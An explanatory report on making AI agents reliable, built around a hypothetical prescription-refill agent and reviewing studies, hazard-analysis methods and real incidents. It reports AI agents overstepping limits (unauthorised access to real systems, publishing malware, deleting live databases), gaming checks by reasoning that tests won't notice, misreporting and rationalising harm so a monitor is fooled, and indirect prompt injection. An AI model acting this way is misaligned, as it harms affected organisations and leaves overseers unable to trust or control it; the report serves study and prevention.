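# Making AI systems complete high-stakes tasks reliably

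## What it means for an AI system to be reliable

In engineering, reliability is how dependably a system does its job. Engineers have long demanded it of aircraft and reactor controls, and researchers now ask about it in AI systems, especially those that not only answer questions but also issue refunds, edit code and change database records. Such a system can often succeed at a task and still sometimes fail, and some of those failures cause harm that nobody intended. This can happen even when the system isn't pursuing a wrong goal (misalignment) and nobody is attacking it.

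Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, apply the engineering definition of reliability to AI. A system is reliable if it performs its intended function dependably, over a stated period, under stated operating conditions, and with evidence to back the claim. The conditions cover who uses the system, what inputs it receives and which tools it depends on. A reliability claim means little unless it states these conditions. Even then, earlier test results may no longer apply once someone changes the model, the prompt or a tool.

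### Agents, runs and steps

In this report, an agent is an AI model that acts through tools, over many steps, to finish a task. The term has narrowed since older textbooks applied it to anything that perceives its environment and acts on it, which, as *AI Agents That Matter* points out, includes a thermostat. A tool is software that the model can call on, such as a database query or a payment form. A step is one decision and the action that follows from it, and a run is one attempt by an agent at one task.

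Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing by the developer of the Claude models, points out that any test of an agent tests both the model and its harness, the software that feeds the model inputs and returns the results of its tool calls. The guide also defines the outcome of a run as the state of the world at the end, whatever the agent reports. If an agent says it has booked a flight, for example, the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

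A hypothetical clinic receives 1,000 repeat-prescription requests a day and gives them to a refill agent. The agent handles each request in one run of 12 steps, such as identifying the patient, opening the record, and comparing the request with the current prescription. That makes 12,000 steps a day, any of which can go wrong. The agent has write access to prescriptions, so its actions can change what a pharmacy dispenses.

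### Capability, reliability and safety

Reliability is how dependably an AI system does the task it was given, across repeated runs and ordinary variation in conditions. It differs from capability, which is what the system can do at least some of the time. Anthropic recommends first putting a hard task in a test suite that measures capability, where the agent usually fails it. Once the agent passes nearly every time, the task can move to a suite that engineers run continuously to check that the agent still does it reliably.

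Capability and reliability do not improve at the same rate. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models from three companies, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on general assistant work and simulated customer service, running every task five times. Agents that could solve a task often failed it on a repeat attempt. Over 24 months, capability rose rapidly but reliability, which the researchers break down into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, improved only slightly. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach the same task. The evidence is limited to two benchmarks, and the customer-service one had only 26 tasks after the researchers removed those with known errors. Still, the finding is encouraging for anyone who has to use a less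 capable system, because such a system can be dependable within a narrow job even when a more capable replacement may not be.

In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues (2004) distinguish reliability, which they define as "continuity of correct service", from safety, the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and the environment. They warn that some qualities people want from a computer system conflict, such as safety and availability.

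A refill agent that refused every request would never write a wrong dose, but it would never renew a prescription either. Avižienis and colleagues count delivering no service as incorrect service, so this agent would fail on all of its thousand daily requests. Its refusals could also harm patients by leaving them without medicine. Some refusals are right, however. Pan and colleagues treat it as reliable behaviour when a system detects that its reasoning is incomplete or unsupported and passes the case to a person. Before anyone can score the agent, someone has to write down which refusals count as failures.

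A system can be reliable and still unsafe, argues Nancy Leveson, who has worked on software in safety-critical systems for nearly 40 years. Her example, in a column in *Communications of the ACM*, is a gun that is equally reliable in an empty desert and a crowded mall but safe to fire only in the desert. She also claims that virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements, with the program doing what its specification demanded. In the Boeing 787 battery fires, for example, the software met all its requirements, according to her slides, but it shut down various electronics, including ventilation, and smoke could not be redirected outside the cabin.

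The clinic could make the same kind of error in its written instructions. Suppose it instructs the agent to renew any prescription from the past year, forgetting that one drug requires a blood test before each renewal. An agent that follows the instructions perfectly will renew that drug even for patients who haven't had the blood test. Evaluations that compare the agent's behaviour with the instructions won't detect the error.

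Avižienis and colleagues would say that the agent with the wrong instructions has failed, because they judge failure against the system's purpose, and the document describing that purpose can itself contain a fault. This definition removes much of the difference between reliability and safety. Leveson still separates the two, because a chemical plant can reliably serve its purpose of producing chemicals while polluting everything around it. She writes that high reliability is "neither necessary nor sufficient for safety". *Is There a Direct Correlation Between Reliability & Safety?*, by an engineer with more than 30 years in the reliability field, accepts that either can occur without the other but argues that the two are correlated. That seems fair, but the correlation doesn't help a clinic that has the wrong instructions.

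It is less clear how far Leveson's point about requirements applies to AI agents. Her evidence is her own reading of hundreds of accident reports. Conventional software mostly does what its programmers wrote, but an AI agent can be given good instructions and still break them. In an incident that Rabanser and colleagues cite, Replit's AI assistant deleted a production database despite instructions that forbade it. The clinic therefore has to worry about whether the agent will follow its instructions, as well as whether those instructions are right.

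### Random and systematic failures

Two agents can have the same average success rate and still need quite different treatment. For example, both might fail at one task in ten, but one fails at the same tasks every time while the other fails at different tasks on different days.

Safety engineers call a failure systematic if it recurs whenever the same conditions do, and random if it occurs intermittently. The terms are standard in IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems. Electropedia's *systematic failure* (2014) repeats the standard's definition of a failure that follows deterministically from some cause and can be eliminated only by changing the design, the procedures or another relevant factor. Lundteigen and Rausand's *Failures and Failure Classification* uses the same standard's definition of random hardware failures, which result from degradation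 and occur at unpredictable times. The IADC Lexicon's *Random Failure* extends the idea to people, whose attention lapses under stress or tiredness. According to a note to the standard, reproduced in *Systematic and random error in systems*, engineers can predict the rate of random hardware failures with reasonable accuracy, but they cannot do so for systematic failures because the events that lead to them are hard to foresee.

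Avižienis and colleagues describe any failure as the end of a chain that starts with a fault, which is a flaw in the system or a disturbance from outside. An internal fault lies dormant until some input or condition activates it. It then produces an error, which they define as a wrong state inside the system. A failure occurs when an error reaches the outside and the service goes wrong, though many errors never get that far.

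Suppose the model behind the refill agent tends to confuse milligrams with millilitres. This tendency is a fault, and it has no effect while patients ask only for tablets. When a patient requests a liquid medicine, the agent carries a wrong dose forward in its working notes, which is an error. A later step may reread the original prescription and correct the dose. If no step does, the agent writes the wrong dose to the record, which is a failure. The agent's failure is then a fault in the clinic, which stays dormant until a pharmacist dispenses from the record.

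Conventional software has no parts that wear out, so in a sense all its failures are systematic. But Avižienis and colleagues distinguish solid faults, which engineers can trigger at will, from elusive faults, which need some rare combination of internal state and outside requests. Most of the faults left in large, complex programs are elusive, and the failures they cause look random because nobody can reproduce them.

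A language model adds variation of its own because it normally picks each piece of its output by sampling from a set of probabilities. The same request can therefore lead to different actions on different runs. Rabanser and colleagues turned sampling off wherever the model allowed it and still saw differences between runs, which they attributed to factors such as rounding in the arithmetic and the load from other users on the server.

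Models also tend to repeat the same errors. In *MortarBench*, Toles, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested models on questions that mortgage officers ask about applicants' finances, and generated two sets of documents for each question and answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro was 10.7 times as likely to get a question wrong on one set when it had got it wrong on the other as when it had got it right. The ratio for the other models ranged from 3.0 to 6.8. Toles and colleagues conclude that false beliefs, rather than chance, cause the overwhelming majority of errors.

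The ratio alone does not support that conclusion, because a hard question is hard both times. A model that guessed blindly among four answers on 30% of the questions, and got the rest right, would also have a ratio of about ten. Their reading of Gemini's reasoning is better evidence, because they found persistent misconceptions among 36 wrong answers, such as the belief that all wire transfers are international. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) avoids the problem with the ratio by comparing the wrong answers themselves. Models had to follow a path through an image and report a sequence of eight colours. When two runs of a model both failed on an image, they gave the same wrong sequence in 42% to 74% of cases, depending on the model. Blind guessing would almost never produce the same wrong sequence twice, because there are so many possible sequences.

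Those tasks end in a single answer. On longer tasks, a larger share of the error is random. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) generally ran models from 2025 at least 30 times on each question or task and split their error into bias, which stayed the same across runs, and variance, which changed from run to run. The longer a model reasoned, or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. Even on the same question, longer runs varied more than shorter ones and were about as accurate. We should expect an agent that takes 12 steps over a prescription to make both kinds of error.

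Chance failures and systematic failures need different remedies. A second attempt may rescue a run that failed by chance, but it will tend to repeat a misconception. Avižienis and colleagues make a similar point about backup computers, where running the same design again can handle elusive faults but solid faults require a separate design. Systematic failures also do more harm at high volume. If the refill agent, which handles 1,000 requests a day, misreads one type of prescription, it will misread it for every patient who has that type until somebody notices.

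### Reviewed and unreviewed use

How reliable an AI system must be depends on how much harm a failure would do and on whether anyone reviews the system's output. A bad variable name from a coding assistant wastes a few seconds, while a tenfold dose of a drug can kill. Rabanser and colleagues distinguish augmentation, where a person approves the output before it takes effect, from automation, where the output is the final action. A system that succeeds on 90% of tasks, with no way to tell which ones will fail, can be good enough as an assistant but unacceptable as an agent that acts alone. *New Paper*, a plainer account of the same research by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, describes a reliability "discount" for tools whose output someone reviews. This discount helps to explain why so many programmers adopted coding assistants that still made many errors.

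Human review reduces the harm from an AI system's errors only if the reviewer catches them. Pan and colleagues describe a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure and presents it as current to a technician, who accepts it. The repair is wrong even though no single component has obviously failed. They also cite a report that Deloitte Australia prepared for the government, which contained references to nonexistent works and an invented quotation from a court.

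Without a reviewer, no one has a chance to catch an AI system's error before it takes effect. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, should have let its user confirm a purchase but made it without confirmation. According to Inside Privacy's summary, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that agents' autonomy gives people less opportunity to intervene before a failure does harm, and that no combination of current methods eliminates failures entirely.

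Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan argued that 99% accuracy is not enough to make unpredictable failures tolerable in unsupervised, high-stakes work. They would want accuracy somewhere between 99.9% and 99.999% before they stopped worrying about how predictable the failures were, and they doubted that agents built on language models were on track to reach that level. They presented this doubt as a forecast about a fast-moving field.

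The clinic could run the same refill agent with or without a doctor signing each renewal it drafts. A doctor who spots a wrong dose can correct it before signing, but if the agent uses its write access without a signature, the wrong dose goes to the pharmacy. With 1,000 requests a day, the clinic will feel some pressure to drop the signature, since reading every draft uses up much of the time the agent saves.

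## Telling a mistake from misalignment or an attack

Suppose the refill agent doubles a patient's dose. It may have misread the record, which would be a mistake. It may have learned that patients complain less when they get more medicine, and be trying to reduce complaints, which would be misalignment. Or the patient may have typed into the request form that the doctor had already approved the higher dose, which would be an attack. The prescription looks the same in all three cases, but the right fix depends on the cause. Retraining the model, for example, won't stop patients from lying on the form.

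An agent must therefore be competent in ordinary conditions, have aims that match what people want, and keep behaving correctly when an opponent chooses its inputs.

Paul Christiano's *Clarifying "AI alignment"* (2018) calls an AI system aligned if it is trying to do what its operator wants, so an aligned system can still misunderstand an instruction or get a fact wrong. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks et al., 2021) lists robustness and alignment as separate research problems. In 2025, Google DeepMind divided the risks of advanced AI into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. Misuse covers people who direct a system to do harm, and structural risks come from the interaction of many people and systems, none of them clearly at fault. In this scheme, a misaligned system knows that it is causing harm its developer did not intend, while a mistaken one does not.

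Researchers who measure reliability usually set aside security and value alignment. Rabanser and colleagues measured how agents behave under natural variation and incidental faults, and excluded both attacks and value alignment. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, covers robustness and system security at length but treats value alignment only as context. A clinic that picks a model for its reliability scores has learned little about how the model will respond to a forged note, or what it will do when finishing a task would require breaking a rule.

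### Rare faults and attackers

Suppose the refill agent writes a wrong dose on one input in a million. At 1,000 requests a day, ordinary use would trigger this fault about once every 1,000 days, or nearly three years, a rate most clinics would accept. A test on 10,000 typical requests would have about a 1% chance of including such an input.

An attacker who finds an input that triggers a wrong dose can send it ten times a day and cause ten wrong doses, 10,000 times the ordinary rate. The agent remains as reliable as before on ordinary requests. Finding such an input by blind guessing would take about a million tries, but attackers can search faster by adjusting inputs that almost work, practising on their own copy if the model is public, and sharing what they find.

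An agent's inputs also include everything it reads while it works. Qi and colleagues describe a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, since patched, that let a specially written email expose sensitive data without any action by the user. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. The attacker hides instructions in material that the agent will retrieve, and the agent follows them instead of treating them as data. The refill agent reads letters from other hospitals, so the clinic has to worry about who can send letters as well as who can submit requests.

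Retrying can correct an agent's chance error, but it helps little against an attack because the attacker's input is still there on the second attempt. Average success rates are also little help, because the clinic needs to know how much effort it would take to find an input that causes a dangerous failure. To learn that, it has to hire people to look for one.

### Reliable agents with the wrong aims

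A misaligned agent can be reliable in the sense that it does the same thing every time. If the clinic scored its agent only on how few patients complained, the agent might learn to renew every prescription, including those a doctor should review, and it would still pass any test of consistency.

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic examined training episodes in which its model Claude Mythos 5 recognised a constraint, justified breaking it and then broke it. A classifier flagged 2% to 3% of episodes, depending on the stage of training. In about 42% of the flagged episodes, the model argued that the tests would not check. In one, it noted that force-quitting a program broke its instructions, but that only the final state of the files would be graded. An agent that learns this habit may finish more tasks and so score better on a benchmark that checks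 only the result.

The opposite case is an agent with good aims that follows every rule it can see but occasionally opens the record of another patient with the same name. Training it for months to care more about patients would not prevent this error, but adding a date-of-birth check would probably fix it in an afternoon.

### Finding the cause of a failure

Suppose the refill agent renews a drug without the blood test that its instructions require. The clinic can investigate with five checks, ideally in a copy of the system that sends nothing to a pharmacy.

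| Test | Result | What it suggests | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect the inputs for manipulation, and rerun the case without any suspect text | The failure stops | An attack | Keep outsiders' text from acting as instructions, and restrict what the agent can change |
| Rerun the same case many times | The agent fails only sometimes | A failure with a large element of chance | Add repeat attempts, or a check before the action |
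| | The agent fails every time | A misconception, a bad instruction or a wrong aim | Use the next three tests to find out which |
| Supply the missing information, such as the date of the last blood test | The failure stops | A mistake due to ignorance | Show the agent this information at the step where it matters |
| | The agent mentions the information and renews anyway | Misalignment, or a poor grasp of the rule | Take away write access and retrain or replace the model |
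| Show a fresh copy of the model the record and the renewal, and ask whether the renewal was acceptable | The copy approves | The model does not know the rule | Write the rule down clearly, or train the model on it |
| | The copy objects | The model knows the rule but did not apply it | Have a fresh copy review such renewals |
| Change the incentives, for example by letting the agent pass the case to a doctor without any penalty | The failure stops | Pressure to finish the task | Reward the agent for stopping when it should |

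The clinic should inspect the inputs before rerunning the task. If a patient's forged note caused the failure, the note will be there on every rerun, and the agent will look as if it has a misconception. The clinic also has to rerun the task many times, because an agent that fails one time in 20 has a 77% chance of getting through five reruns without failing.

A fresh copy is useful because an agent's earlier steps affect its later judgement. If the copy objects to the renewal, the original agent may have lost track of the rule during a long run, or it may have reasoned its way around the rule to finish the task. The incentive test helps to separate these explanations. When stopping carries no penalty, an agent that has lost track of the rule will probably keep forgetting it, while an agent that was under pressure to finish should stop.

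### Does random failure mean an innocent mistake?

It is tempting to treat a failure that varies from run to run as an accident, and one that recurs as a sign of a wrong goal. *The Hot Mess of AI*, by Hägele and colleagues, who worked mostly within or alongside Anthropic's fellowship programme, turns this intuition into a measurement. They wanted to know whether very capable AI systems will fail by consistently pursuing goals that nobody intended or by taking actions that serve no goal at all. The formula behind their split of error into bias and variance is:

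error = bias² + variance

They then defined "error-incoherence" as the share of the total error that comes from variance. It is 0 if the model makes the same error every time and 1 if its errors have no consistent direction. Suppose the right dose is 10 mg. An agent that always writes 12 mg has a squared error of 4, all of it from bias. An agent that writes 8 mg half the time and 12 mg the other half also has an average squared error of 4, but its average dose is correct, so all of its error comes from variance.

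The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge (the GPQA and MMLU benchmarks), repairs to real software (SWE-bench), and questions designed to reveal unsafe attitudes, such as how a model would respond to being disconnected. For multiple-choice questions, they used a version of the formula that compares probabilities. For software repairs, they recorded which tests each attempt passed.

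The share of error due to variance grew with the length of a run, even among attempts at the same question. Model size had a less uniform effect. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions but slightly less consistent errors on the hardest ones, though this second trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small models to imitate an optimisation algorithm step by step. As model size increased, bias fell faster than variance, which suggests that the models learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it steadily.

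Hägele and colleagues concluded that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They think this makes alignment research on badly specified goals and reward hacking more important. In reward hacking, a model earns a high score in training in ways its designers did not intend.

The blogger RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, objected that error-incoherence is only a ratio, so a model with very little error of either kind could have a high ratio and still be competent enough to pursue a harmful goal. He also argued that the small models in the imitation experiment failed because they lacked ability, so their bias has nothing to do with misalignment. He read most of the experiments as showing that larger models were at least as consistent as smaller ones. One of the researchers replied under the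 post that the word "coherence" had caused a lot of confusion, suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name, and agreed that some of the writing overstated the implications for alignment.

Another problem with using the ratio to tell mistakes from misalignment is that any rare failure will look incoherent, whatever caused it. Suppose an agent does some forbidden thing on a given task with probability p, and each run is scored 1 if it does the thing and 0 if it doesn't, with 0 as the target. The average squared error is then p, the squared bias is p², and the variance is p(1 − p), so variance makes up 1 − p of the error. If an agent deliberately falsified a record in one run out of 20, variance would make up 95% of its error. Conversely, a model that believes all wire transfers are international, like one in the mortgage tests described earlier, will look biased although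 it has no wrong goal.

The tasks also gave misalignment little chance to appear. Hägele and colleagues do not think there was a meaningful gap between what training rewarded and what the designers wanted on these tasks, and they worry that bias would come to dominate where such a gap exists. The study is better evidence about remedies. When the researchers averaged several of o4-mini's answers to each question, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, but bias didn't change. They point out that averaging is impractical for an agent acting in the world, which usually can't undo its first attempt and try again.

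### Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents

In 2026 Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In each test, the model had to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a fictional target. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. None of the prompts specified which systems were in scope. In the incident that most concerned Anthropic, Mythos 5 published malicious software on a public site, and 15 outside systems installed it.

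In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) called the three incidents known at the time "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". In September, after experiments on the transcripts, Anthropic instead attributed them to two forms of misalignment. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies its actions. The other was recklessness, a willingness to keep working on a task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said it believed.

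#### The case for a mistake

The people who ran the tests gave the models false information at the start. Such exercises often contain realistic details, so those details are not clear evidence that a target is real. The models' assigned task was also to attack a system. Anthropic found no attempt to conceal anything and no goal beyond that task.

Some of the models' behaviour in the diagnostic tests also looks well-intentioned. When researchers replayed the Mythos 5 transcript with an added line stating that the target was live on the public internet, the model never continued by its original route, although in 22% of the replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. An internal research model broke into a real company's system after its assigned target shut down partway through the exercise. In replays where the instructions let it end a broken task without penalty, it always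 did so within four turns of discovering the shutdown. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task eight times, but the command for doing so did not work.

Claude Opus 4.7 made a different error. It recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company had agreed to take part. In replays it acted against the real system about 69% of the time. Adding evidence that the business was genuine made almost no difference. A notice that access was not permitted cut the rate to about 23%, and in nearly all of those cases the model only read from the system. A firmer note from the operator cut the rate to zero. This is what we would expect if the model mistakenly believed it had permission. The belief was careless, though, because the model questioned its authorisation in only 1.5% of replays, and when researchers asked who had granted it, the model always conceded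 that nobody had.

#### The case for misalignment

Mythos 5 had the information it needed and could interpret it correctly. When researchers showed fresh copies of the model the results of its actions one at a time, the copies classified 79% as signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled about 1% that way.

Stronger evidence that its target was real changed what Mythos 5 said far more than what it did. When the model was about to commit to its plan, such evidence raised the share of replays in which it said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. It still went ahead in about 45% of replays, roughly as often as without the evidence. In other replays, researchers waited for the model to admit some chance of real harm, then asked why it was continuing. In 56% of cases, it withdrew the admission and insisted that everything was simulated. It stopped or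 scaled back in only 7%.

Mythos 5 also acknowledged possible harm more often when the researchers described the question as a private note that operators would not see (27% of answers) than when they asked an ordinary question (13%). Anthropic calls the effect small. Attempts to read the model's internal state were inconclusive, with weak hints that it was less sure that the scenario was a simulation than it claimed.

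Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays when a reminder about scope was the last thing it read before acting, but in 40% when three of its own turns came in between. This result fits either account. Perhaps the model lost track of the rule, or perhaps its commitment to the plan outweighed the rule. Either way, an important rule for the 12-step refill agent should appear just before the step that changes the prescription, though nobody has shown that the effect is as large outside these exercises.

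#### Weighing the two

Whether an incident is a mistake or misalignment depends heavily on what counts as knowing about the harm. Misalignment seems the better description of the Mythos 5 incident. The model never tested systematically whether the internet it had reached was real, and it explained away the evidence it came across. People don't usually excuse a person who avoids finding out. The incident could still be a mistake if misalignment requires consciously recognising the harm, because Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone. The Opus 4.7 and early Opus 4.6 incidents look closer to reckless mistakes. The internal research model's incident falls somewhere in between, because the model did run tests but was biased towards reading the results as signs of a simulation, which it later admitted when researchers asked.

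These judgements rest mainly on Anthropic's own experiments, and the company relied heavily on AI graders to classify the results. It has agreed to an independent investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

A single good run is weak evidence of how a model usually behaves. In July, Anthropic was somewhat encouraged that the internal research model had stopped its attack after recognising a real company. When researchers replayed that moment, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time.

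A model's stated reasons can mislead its overseers too. Anthropic ran one of its AI monitors over the Mythos 5 transcript, with and without the model's reasoning. With the reasoning, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the model's talk of a simulation led it to classify them as harmless. Without the reasoning, it flagged about 50%. Anyone investigating a failure should examine the agent's actions before reading its explanation of them.

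Correcting the network settings and listing the permitted systems would probably have prevented all four incidents, but it would not have removed the underlying tendency. Anthropic later built simulated exercises whose only solutions lay outside the permitted scope, and Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33% of runs. The exercises were designed to provoke such behaviour, and the models were right when they concluded that the settings were simulated, so the rates are weak evidence about ordinary use. A separate test by the UK AI Security Institute provides stronger evidence. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. The institute had deliberately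 enabled internet access, so an accidental connection can't explain those actions.

Training seems to reduce the tendency. Anthropic has built training tasks that are impossible for a legitimate reason and that reward the model only for accepting failure. It left early versions of these tasks out of the final Mythos 5's training, partly because of weak evidence that they made the model lazy, and its employees found the resulting model much more usable. A later comparison included a version of Mythos 5 trained on a broader set of such tasks. On a scale of biased reasoning where 10 is worst, that version had a median score of 2 and the released model had a median of 4. Anthropic now considers leaving the tasks out a mistake.

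## Listing the dangerous failures and setting a target

Anthropic studied its cybersecurity incidents after the models had broken into real systems. Before anyone tests the refill agent, a clinic that plans to install it can do some of this work by listing the ways the agent could harm a patient. Without a list, testers tend to measure whatever is easy to count, such as the share of requests the agent completes. An agent that completes 99% of requests could still be writing ten times the correct dose in some of the remaining 1%.

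### Failure mode and effects analysis

Engineers often start with failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025) describes it as a bottom-up method in which the analyst considers how each component could fail and predicts the effect on the rest of the system.

Pan and colleagues adapt the method to AI systems. For each failure they also record the likely cause, the signal that would reveal it and the control that would prevent or limit it. They look beyond the model to data, tools, human and organisational processes, attacks and governance. A few rows for the refill agent might look like this:

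| Part | How it could fail | Effect | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient search | It returns someone with the same name | One patient gets another's medicine | The dates of birth differ |
| Medical record | It shows an old list of medicines | The agent renews a dose that the doctor has since lowered | A recent hospital letter gives a different dose |
| Model | It confuses milligrams with millilitres | The agent writes a wrong dose | The new dose differs from the last one |
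| Prescription form | It times out after saving, so the agent submits it again | The patient gets a double supply | Two identical entries appear minutes apart |
| Reviewing doctor | The doctor signs drafts without reading them | Errors from every other row get through | Approvals take two or three seconds |

FMEA works best when an analyst can study the parts separately and then add up the results. The refill agent doesn't fit this well, because the same model performs all 12 steps and each step relies on notes from earlier ones. If the model confuses two units when it reads a prescription, it may well confuse them again when it checks its own work.

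### Unsafe control actions

Leveson developed another method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), partly to deal with accidents in which no component fails. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes a Navy pilot who aimed at the aircraft in front and tried to fire a dummy missile, as the test plan required. The software was designed to substitute a better-placed missile if something was in the way, and because an antenna was blocking the dummy, it fired a live one. Nobody involved seems to have known about this feature, and an analyst looking for broken parts would not have found any.

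STPA begins with the losses that people want to avoid and the conditions that could lead to them. The analyst then draws a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system, and what information each controller gets back. In the clinic, the doctor sets rules for the agent, the agent changes the record, and the pharmacist dispenses from it. The analyst can use the diagram to find missing information before considering any failure. For example, if the agent has to withhold a drug until the patient has had a blood test, it needs to see the date of the last test.

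Next, the analyst asks when each control action (here, a command that changes something) would be unsafe. Leveson and Thomas give four possibilities, shown in the table for renewing a prescription.

| How the action could be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| The agent does not take it | A patient with epilepsy runs out of medicine |
| The agent takes it | The agent renews a drug for a patient who has not had the required blood test |
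| The agent takes it too early, too late or in the wrong order | The agent renews the old dose before reading a hospital letter that halves it |
| The action lasts too long or stops too soon | A repeat authorisation runs for a year when the doctor wanted a review after three months |

Every entry should include the context that makes the action unsafe, because an action such as renewing a prescription is usually safe. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) applies the same four questions to the development of advanced AI, and typically finds several unsafe versions of each action. At this stage the analyst ignores existing safeguards, which seems wise because people who believe that a pharmacist will catch an error may leave it off the list. The analyst works out what could cause each unsafe action only after making the list.

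*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to a simple hypothetical agent that resolves clashes in a user's calendar, using tools that list events, change events and send email. The user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. The agent rightly moves the meeting, but it mentions the treatment in its email to colleagues, even though every tool has worked correctly.

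To anticipate such cases, Doshi and colleagues list everyone the agent affects, including people who never use it. They write down what each person values and turn each value into a possible loss. The user values privacy, so one loss is a leak of private information. Coworkers value prompt notice, so another is a late message. The analyst derives requirements from the losses that matter enough, and programmers can sometimes turn those requirements into rules that software enforces on every tool call. The refill agent's list should include the patient's family, who may see a message on a shared phone.

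Leveson writes that in every comparison so far, STPA has found all the scenarios that older methods found, plus many more, at much lower cost. She developed the method, and the handbook's evidence is mainly workshop presentations, so the claim deserves some caution. A slide published by INCOSE, a professional body for systems engineers, suggests using FMEA for failures that may not be dangerous and STPA for dangers that may not involve a failure. The clinic could use FMEA for its software and STPA for its instructions, where it might forget the blood test. Neither method estimates how often a failure will occur, and both depend on what the analysts can imagine.

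### Databases that agents deleted

Real incidents can reveal failures that people wouldn't think to list. Between July 2025 and July 2026, coding agents deleted several live databases. In all the cases below, an agent could change records people relied on, though none of the cases involved medicine.

#### Replit, July 2025

Jason Lemkin, who founded the software community SaaStr, spent nine days building an app with Replit's agent. He had declared a freeze on changes, and according to SaaStr he had warned the agent eleven times in capital letters. The agent responded to empty results from some database queries by running destructive commands. Fortune (2025) reported that these deleted data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

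The commands reached live data because the app used one database for both development and real use, which Lemkin's team had not realised. Replit also had no mode that let users discuss plans with the agent while preventing it from changing anything. Afterwards, the agent told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but he did. SaaStr describes this as deception, but also notes that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on restoring data, so the claim may have been a mistake. Replit then began separating development databases from live ones automatically and announced a planning-only mode.

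#### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software for car rental firms. Its founder, Jer Crane, was using Claude Opus 4.6 through the coding tool Cursor for a routine job in a staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes. Crane writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It searched for an access token, found one in an unrelated file, and sent a single command to the cloud provider, Railway. The volume held the live database. The deletion took nine seconds. It happened on a Friday, and the next morning customers arrived at rental firms that had no record of their bookings.

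Crane had created the token to manage web domains and did not know it could delete storage. He writes that Railway offered no way to restrict tokens. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, replies for Railway that narrower tokens existed, but concedes that the token-creation process did not make this choice obvious. Deletions made through Railway's website could be reversed for 48 hours, but those made through its programming interface took effect at once. This hazard was already known. In Railway's *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a support thread about data another customer lost on 13 April, an employee explains that the interface bypasses the 48-hour safeguard.

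The command also hid the volume's ordinary backups, so Crane restored a three-month-old copy. Railway later recovered the full database from its own systems and extended the 48-hour delay to its programming interface.

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging copy. Such an explanation is weak evidence of what caused the behaviour, as the Mythos 5 transcripts showed. The agent also quoted a rule against destructive "git commands" (git is a program that tracks versions of code). The rule's intent was obvious, but its wording didn't cover a deletion through a cloud provider, a gap that a hazard analysis might have found.

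#### Claude Opus 5, July 2026

AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) records a developer's report that Claude Opus 5 wiped the live database of a personal website. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) gives more detail, based on what the developer wrote on Reddit. The developer had connected the agent directly to the live database and let it run commands and repair the database's structure on its own. The agent used Prisma, a tool that plans database changes by replaying earlier ones in a disposable copy called a shadow database. The agent gave Prisma the live database's address in place of the shadow database's.

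Prisma empties the shadow database at the start of every run, without a confirmation prompt. This removed the contents of all 22 tables. Prisma then began to rebuild the tables from outdated files, and two disappeared altogether because those files did not include them. The agent stopped to check for damage and told the developer what it had done. The developer recovered or rebuilt most of the content from backups and other sources.

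In a similar case earlier that month, the engineer Bruno Lemos asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to generate sample data for local testing, according to the AI Incident Database's *Production database servers*. The agent ran the project's tests, and the clean-up afterwards emptied a table of users in the live database because the project's settings listed the live database's address as the test database's address.

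#### The model's part and the system's part

| Incident | What the model did | What the surrounding system allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Replit | Ran destructive commands during a freeze, then gave false advice about recovery | Development work ran on the live database, and nothing enforced the freeze |
| PocketOS | Took on a deletion nobody had requested, and used a token meant for another job | One token could delete anything in the account, immediately and without confirmation |
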